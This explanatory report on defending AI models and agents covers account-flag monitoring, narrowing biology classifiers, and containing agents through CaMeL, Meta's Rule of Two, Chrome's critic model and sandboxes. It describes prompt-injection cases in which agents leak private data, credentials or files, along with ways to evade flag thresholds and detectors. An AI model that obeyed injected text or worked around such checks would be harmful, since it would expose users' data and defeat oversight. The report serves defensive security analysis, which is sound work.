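A provider can get more from the same classifier by counting how often it flags each account. Suppose that the billion requests come from ten million accounts, which send 100 each, and that all 1,000 harmful requests come from 20 of those accounts. If false positives are random, an honest account would average 0.05 flags. Only about 200 honest accounts would have three or more, while the 20 harmful accounts would have dozens each. Reviewing every account with at least three flags would mean checking about 220 accounts, of which one in 11 would be harmful. That is manageable for human reviewers, whereas it would be hopeless for them to check every flagged request when only one in 527 is harmful.

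An attacker can avoid this rule by keeping each account below three flags. For example, they could spread 50 harmful requests over 25 accounts, which would cost $500 at the $20 per account assumed earlier. Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, so they also make this monitoring more effective.

False positives don't fall at random, though, because a virologist may trigger the classifier every day and a novelist may never trigger it. If the 500,000 false blocks were spread over 25,000 biologists and security engineers, each would have about 20 flags. The same rule would then pick out all of them along with the 20 attackers, and only about one in 1,250 of the accounts it picked out would be harmful. Automatic bans under this rule would remove many of the model's most expert users.

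This is the best argument for trusted access. If most of those 25,000 professionals could prove who they were and use a version with fewer restrictions, they would no longer fill the list, and a stranger with 20 flags would look much more suspicious. The arrangement works only if applying is easy, including for students and independent researchers with no well-known employer to vouch for them.

### Narrowing the biology safeguards

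Fable 5's safeguards were broadest in biology, partly because harmless and dangerous research can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A state weapons programme could describe its work in similar terms.

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a crude classifier and improve it later, rather than wait the weeks or months it estimated a more precise one would take. On 7 August it announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

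With advice from experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. After that, people could ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain their symptoms without being sent to another model. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

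Even if all 500,000 false blocks in the example had concerned biology, an 85% cut would leave 75,000, or about 79 for every harmful request caught. The narrower classifier may also miss more harmful requests. If it caught 90% of them instead of 95%, the number that got through would double, from 50 to 100. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a before-and-after catch rate with the announcement. Only the provider and its testers can check whether more attacks succeed, although users can see that there are fewer fallbacks.

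For professional biologists, Anthropic is relying on vetting instead of a better classifier. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology.

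## Containment designs for AI agents

A sandbox can stop an AI agent from sending an email, but it can't stop a jailbreaker from reading a harmful answer. Browser makers' methods therefore transfer best to agents that act with their user's privileges and, like browsers, read pages and messages that anyone could have written. These agents often have access to the user's files and logins too.

### The same-origin policy

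When someone logs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie. The browser sends it back with later requests so the bank can recognise the customer. If any web page could make these requests and read the replies, a recipe site could download its visitors' bank statements.

Under the same-origin policy, browsers generally don't let a script from one origin read data from another. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port. Site isolation later reinforced the policy by putting different sites in different processes.

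The same-origin policy mostly restricts reading, so a malicious page can still make the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in, such as a request to change a setting. This is called cross-site request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a legitimate site to display text that the browser runs as code with that site's origin. Web developers spent years building defences against both.

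An AI agent can get around the same-origin policy without a browser bug. It may read a page from one origin and fill in a form on another, because users often want it to move information between sites. If the first page contains a prompt injection, the page's author may be able to use the agent to reach every site where the user is logged in.

### How agentic browsers mix data

In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described attacks of this kind on several AI browsers, which it didn't name because their makers had declined to coordinate disclosure. It divides an AI browser into four trust zones:

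| Trust zone | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Chat context | The conversation and the agent's working state |
| Third-party servers | The model itself, when another company runs it |
| Browsing origins | Each website the user visits, with the user's private data there |
| External network | The rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents |

An agent's tools move data between these zones. They can bring a stranger's text or a website's private data into the chat, change something on a website, or send data from the chat to the outside. A stranger's text alone may do limited harm. For example, the researchers used a planted document to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The serious attacks combined several movements. Injected text contained instructions to fetch private data from a site where the user was logged in, then include it in a request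 the attacker could observe. The agent's requests carried the user's cookies automatically.

The simplest fix is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies. This works well, but the agent can no longer use the accounts that made it convenient. For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests freely. If it contained one origin, the agent could make requests only to that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could make no requests, since nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

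This rule would have blocked the attack on private data, which involved two origins. But it would also stop an agent from collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, uses that task to explain why agents have to work across sites.

The rule also wouldn't stop an attack that stays within one site. Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious Instagram message. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page, it collected contact names or snippets of other messages, which it could send through Instagram's own chat. Any site that displays strangers' writing has the same weakness.

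### How often injections succeed

Isolation would matter less if models simply ignored injected instructions, and they have become much better at this. Developers have published these success rates for attacks:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan red-teaming benchmark, one attempt | about 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same, after 100 adaptive attempts | about 5–6% |
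| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan injection benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.7 figures come from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and The Decoder reported the figures for the later Claude models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's result as the share of attacks that failed. Only the three results after 15 attempts are directly comparable.

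Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence) if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, and real attackers don't choose at random. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security products, so it benefits from finding successful attacks. But Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that one of their targets was Claude for Chrome.

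The number of attempts matters a great deal, as the Opus 4.7 figures show, but developers often don't report it. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published success rates for different numbers of attempts or compared results with safeguards on and off.

More training may not close the gap, either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one.

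### One email under three defences

Suppose Maya has an agent that can read her email, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the files in her documents folder to an outside address.

If training is the only defence, the model reads Maya's request and the stranger's message as a single text and will almost certainly ignore the stranger. But at a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sends the message to a million people with similar agents would get files from about 1,000 of them. An attacker who specifically wants Maya's files could try 100 versions and succeed about one time in 20. These benchmark rates are only a rough guide to email, but once the model obeys the message, nothing else stops the attack, because the agent already has every tool the attacker needs.

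Maya's provider could add a filter that checks each message for injected instructions before the model reads it. If the filter caught 90% of the messages that would have fooled the model, the number of victims would fall from 1,000 to 100. But in tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks adapted to the detector beat PIGuard, the most resistant one tested, 71% of the time. Against such attacks, a filter that did no better would leave about 710 victims. The filter might also block Maya's AI security newsletter for quoting an example injection.

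Under privilege separation, one model receives Maya's request but none of her mail. It writes a plan to fetch the morning's messages, have them summarised and show her the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages. The stranger's message may take over this second model completely, but the model can still only return a summary. The plan contains no step that opens a file or sends an email, so the agent can't forward Maya's documents.

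The stranger can still corrupt the summary, for example by adding a false claim that Maya's bank wants her to call a certain number. But the stranger no longer has a direct route to her files and now has to deceive Maya herself. Similarly, an attacker who controls a Chrome renderer can still draw a fake page on the screen.

### How CaMeL follows the data

Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind later noticed that it protects the plan but not the data the plan uses. They designed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to protect both.

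Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planning model, which sees only the request, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program gets the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
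2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and passes it to a quarantined model. That model has no tools and returns an address.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to the address, called capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that they record where a value came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits them.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and this address isn't one, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

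An attacker who wrote the email could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's own address. If the system had two separate models but no labels, the agent would send the reminder to that address. This matters more if the user has asked the agent to send Bob a confidential document.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add actions to the plan, although it can affect which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows. The policies limit where data can go. The guarantee doesn't require a model to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker.

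### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival design to CaMeL and reruns CaMeL for comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel with injected attacks. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it, while the rival design completed 59. The researchers had to run CaMeL through an adapter, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

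Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the effect of the policies separately in *The LLMbda Calculus*, using the 16 banking tasks and two models. CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other when the policies were off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on. Attacks succeeded in five of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them. The policies stopped the last few attacks but cut task completion by nearly half, though the exact figures are uncertain with so few tasks.

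Even without policies, CaMeL is less flexible than a normal agent because its planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. A normal agent can try something else when it hits an unexpected error, but CaMeL can follow only the branches in its plan. It works least well when the instructions are themselves in untrusted text. If Maya asks her agent to do whatever her landlord's email says, the planner can't write the plan because it can't read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data.

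Some designers deliberately accept this loss. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes 11 researchers who say their designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks."

CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks involving data about industrial equipment, with no policies configured. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models may be better at anticipating what a plan will need.

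Stronger models also need CaMeL less, at least on this benchmark. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to adaptive ones. That seems right, and it also makes CaMeL's near-perfect AgentDojo scores weak evidence in its favour. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

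### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

The guarantee covers one agent at a time. Suppose one CaMeL agent reads a database and passes a summary to another that sends messages. The first agent treats the summary as untrusted data, but the second receives it as part of its user's instructions. An attack hidden in the database can then change the second agent's plan. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, such an attack sent job applicants' details to an outsider even though every agent was running CaMeL.

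On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. The researchers stopped the remaining attacks by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which lowered task completion on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks data. A secret can influence which step a program skips, but CaMeL labels values based only on the steps that ran, so an attacker can sometimes infer the secret from what the program does next. CaMeL also retries failed plans outside the part of the system that tracks data, so repeated failures can leak a secret bit by bit. These are ordinary software flaws that better engineering can fix.

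To avoid such flaws, Garby and colleagues built their own agent in a language whose data tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. With its checks always on, the agent completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. It does so well partly because its planner can mark a particular piece of untrusted data in advance as acceptable for a particular use. When the researchers removed this option from two of the models, each model's completion rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

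Both successful attacks used that option. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different bill. The agent did what the user had asked, so only a check on the bill itself could have stopped the attack. CaMeL's designers had seen the same case in their own tests and excluded it from what the system was meant to prevent.

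### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Many companies won't rebuild their agents around a custom interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them a simpler rule, which says that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

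Maya's email agent has all three, so it breaks the rule. Her provider could remove A by letting the agent read only messages from people she trusts, so the stranger's message never reaches the model. It could remove B by keeping the agent away from her private mail and files, which would make an email assistant nearly useless. Or it could remove C by letting the agent send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after Maya has checked the draft. Removing C would probably bother her least, because she asked only for a summary.

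Meta credits Chromium's Rule of 2 and Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication as sources for its own rule. A browser developer can often satisfy Chromium's rule by switching to a safe programming language, but an agent developer can't switch to a model that reliably resists injection, because none exists. Meta's rule therefore, in effect, classes every model as unsafe, and it divides Chromium's "high privilege" into what the agent can read and what it can do.

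An agent's capabilities can change during a session. For example, an agent might research a question on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the company's internal files. The order matters because the agent may already have read a prompt injection that could make it leak those files.

Meta published the rule as design advice, without measurements. The rule is meant to prevent only the worst results of an injection, so an agent that satisfies it can still give Maya a false summary. An agent with A and C but no private data could still send spam. Meta also accepts that a design may fail if its human supervisor approves a warning without reading it.

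### Google's agent in Chrome

Google wanted its Chrome agent to work on sites where the user is logged in, so the agent has all three of Meta's properties. Its main model, the planner, reads web pages and is therefore exposed to injections, unlike CaMeL's planner. Google has trained it to resist them, and a classifier scans each page for injected instructions while the planner works. Parker describes several further layers designed for attacks that get past these defenses.

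A separate model called the User Alignment Critic reviews each action the planner proposes. It receives a description of the action but no web content, and vetoes anything that doesn't serve the user's goal. If Maya asks for a T-shirt and the planner tries to open her email, the critic should block the action. Google says CaMeL and the two-model pattern partly inspired this design. Its guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because the critic still has to judge each action. A malicious page can't send text to the critic directly, but a hijacked planner might propose an action that looks relevant to the task.

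Google also limits which websites the agent can use, extending the ideas behind site isolation. For each task, a gating function that sees no web content sorts relevant origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including advertisements embedded in a page it's allowed to read. The agent can therefore copy ingredients from a recipe site to a shop's site, which Trail of Bits' stricter rule would forbid. But the user has to rely on the gating function to choose the right sites, and these limits wouldn't keep out an injection in a product review on the shop's own site.

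In the first release, Google used a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. It planned to adjust the limits after seeing how they affected real tasks. Chrome's designers had made a similar compromise in 2008 to keep existing websites working.

Two other checks don't depend on a model's judgement. Chrome stops the agent from opening an address the model wrote unless it is a known public address, because the model could write one that sends private data to an attacker. The agent must also ask the user before visiting any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. For purchases and messages, Google says only that the agent will "try to" pause for permission. Google offers up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the agent's security boundaries, but Parker gives no success rates for attacks on the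 complete system.

Ordinary browser security also matters for AI agents. Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. A prompt injection could send an agent in one of these browsers to a page that exploits a known flaw, which might let the attacker take over the browser.

### Sandboxes around coding agents

Coding agents need to run commands, and it's hard to predict everything a command will do. Developers can have the operating system enforce limits on every command. Anthropic uses a different containment design for each of three products.

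In the ordinary chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for that session. The agent can't reach the user's computer, so it can do little harm or useful work there.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine. It originally asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox built on features of macOS and Linux. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace, but has no network access by default. The sandbox increased protection while cutting permission requests by 84%, an unusual combination for a security measure.

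Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access the folder the user has chosen and almost nothing else. The user's passwords stay outside it, much as Chrome's browser process keeps cookies away from the renderer. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, but this made the product unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside and kept the code that the agent runs in the virtual machine.

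The isolation also prevents companies' own security software from monitoring for attacks inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic says the standard sandboxing tools worked and the parts it wrote itself failed. For example, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run commands without the user's consent. Willison (2026) praised the company for publishing these details, because makers of sandboxes rarely document their work well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust it.

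Anthropic also tested a case where training barely helped. In February 2026, one of its researchers tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. CaMeL would have missed it too, because it trusts the user's first request, a gap that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies. A sandbox that blocked the outside address or hid the credentials would have stopped the theft.

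### Users who approve everything

Most of these designs ask for the user's approval at some point, and users tend to say yes. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. CaMeL needs someone to write and maintain its policies, and it may also ask about every unfamiliar recipient. Willison worries that its users may stop paying attention too, and he points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when jet-lagged.

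The usual way to keep users from approving requests without reading them is to show fewer requests. Claude Code's sandbox makes most permission requests unnecessary, and Chrome reserves confirmation prompts for actions such as payments. A user who sees one request a week may well read it.

Anthropic has also tried replacing some approvals with a classifier. The classifier blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses roughly 17% of actions that overstep the agent's instructions. Anthropic therefore treats it as one layer within a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

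### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker may not need to break a sandbox if the actions it allows are harmful enough. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox permitted that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox, working as designed, did not block the upload.

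Anthropic's fix was to check whose account each request used as well as where it was going. Anthropic now treats permission to contact an address as permission to use everything available there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point about logins, which may give an agent access to a system without specifying what it should do there.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a less obvious leak. It let an agent email its own user without approval, and Willison explains that such a message could contain images from outside websites. Although the message went only to the user, opening it could trigger an image request that sent private download links to an attacker. The same could happen to Maya under privilege separation if the program that displays her summary loads images from addresses in the text. Her provider would have to treat displaying the summary as a form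 of communication and block those images.

Each of these leaks has a technical fix once somebody notices it. The replaced bill is harder to defend against, because paying the bill is what the user asked for. Maya's provider could require her approval for any payment to a new recipient. She would then have to notice that the account number was wrong, and she might have delegated her bills to an agent because she didn't want to read them.
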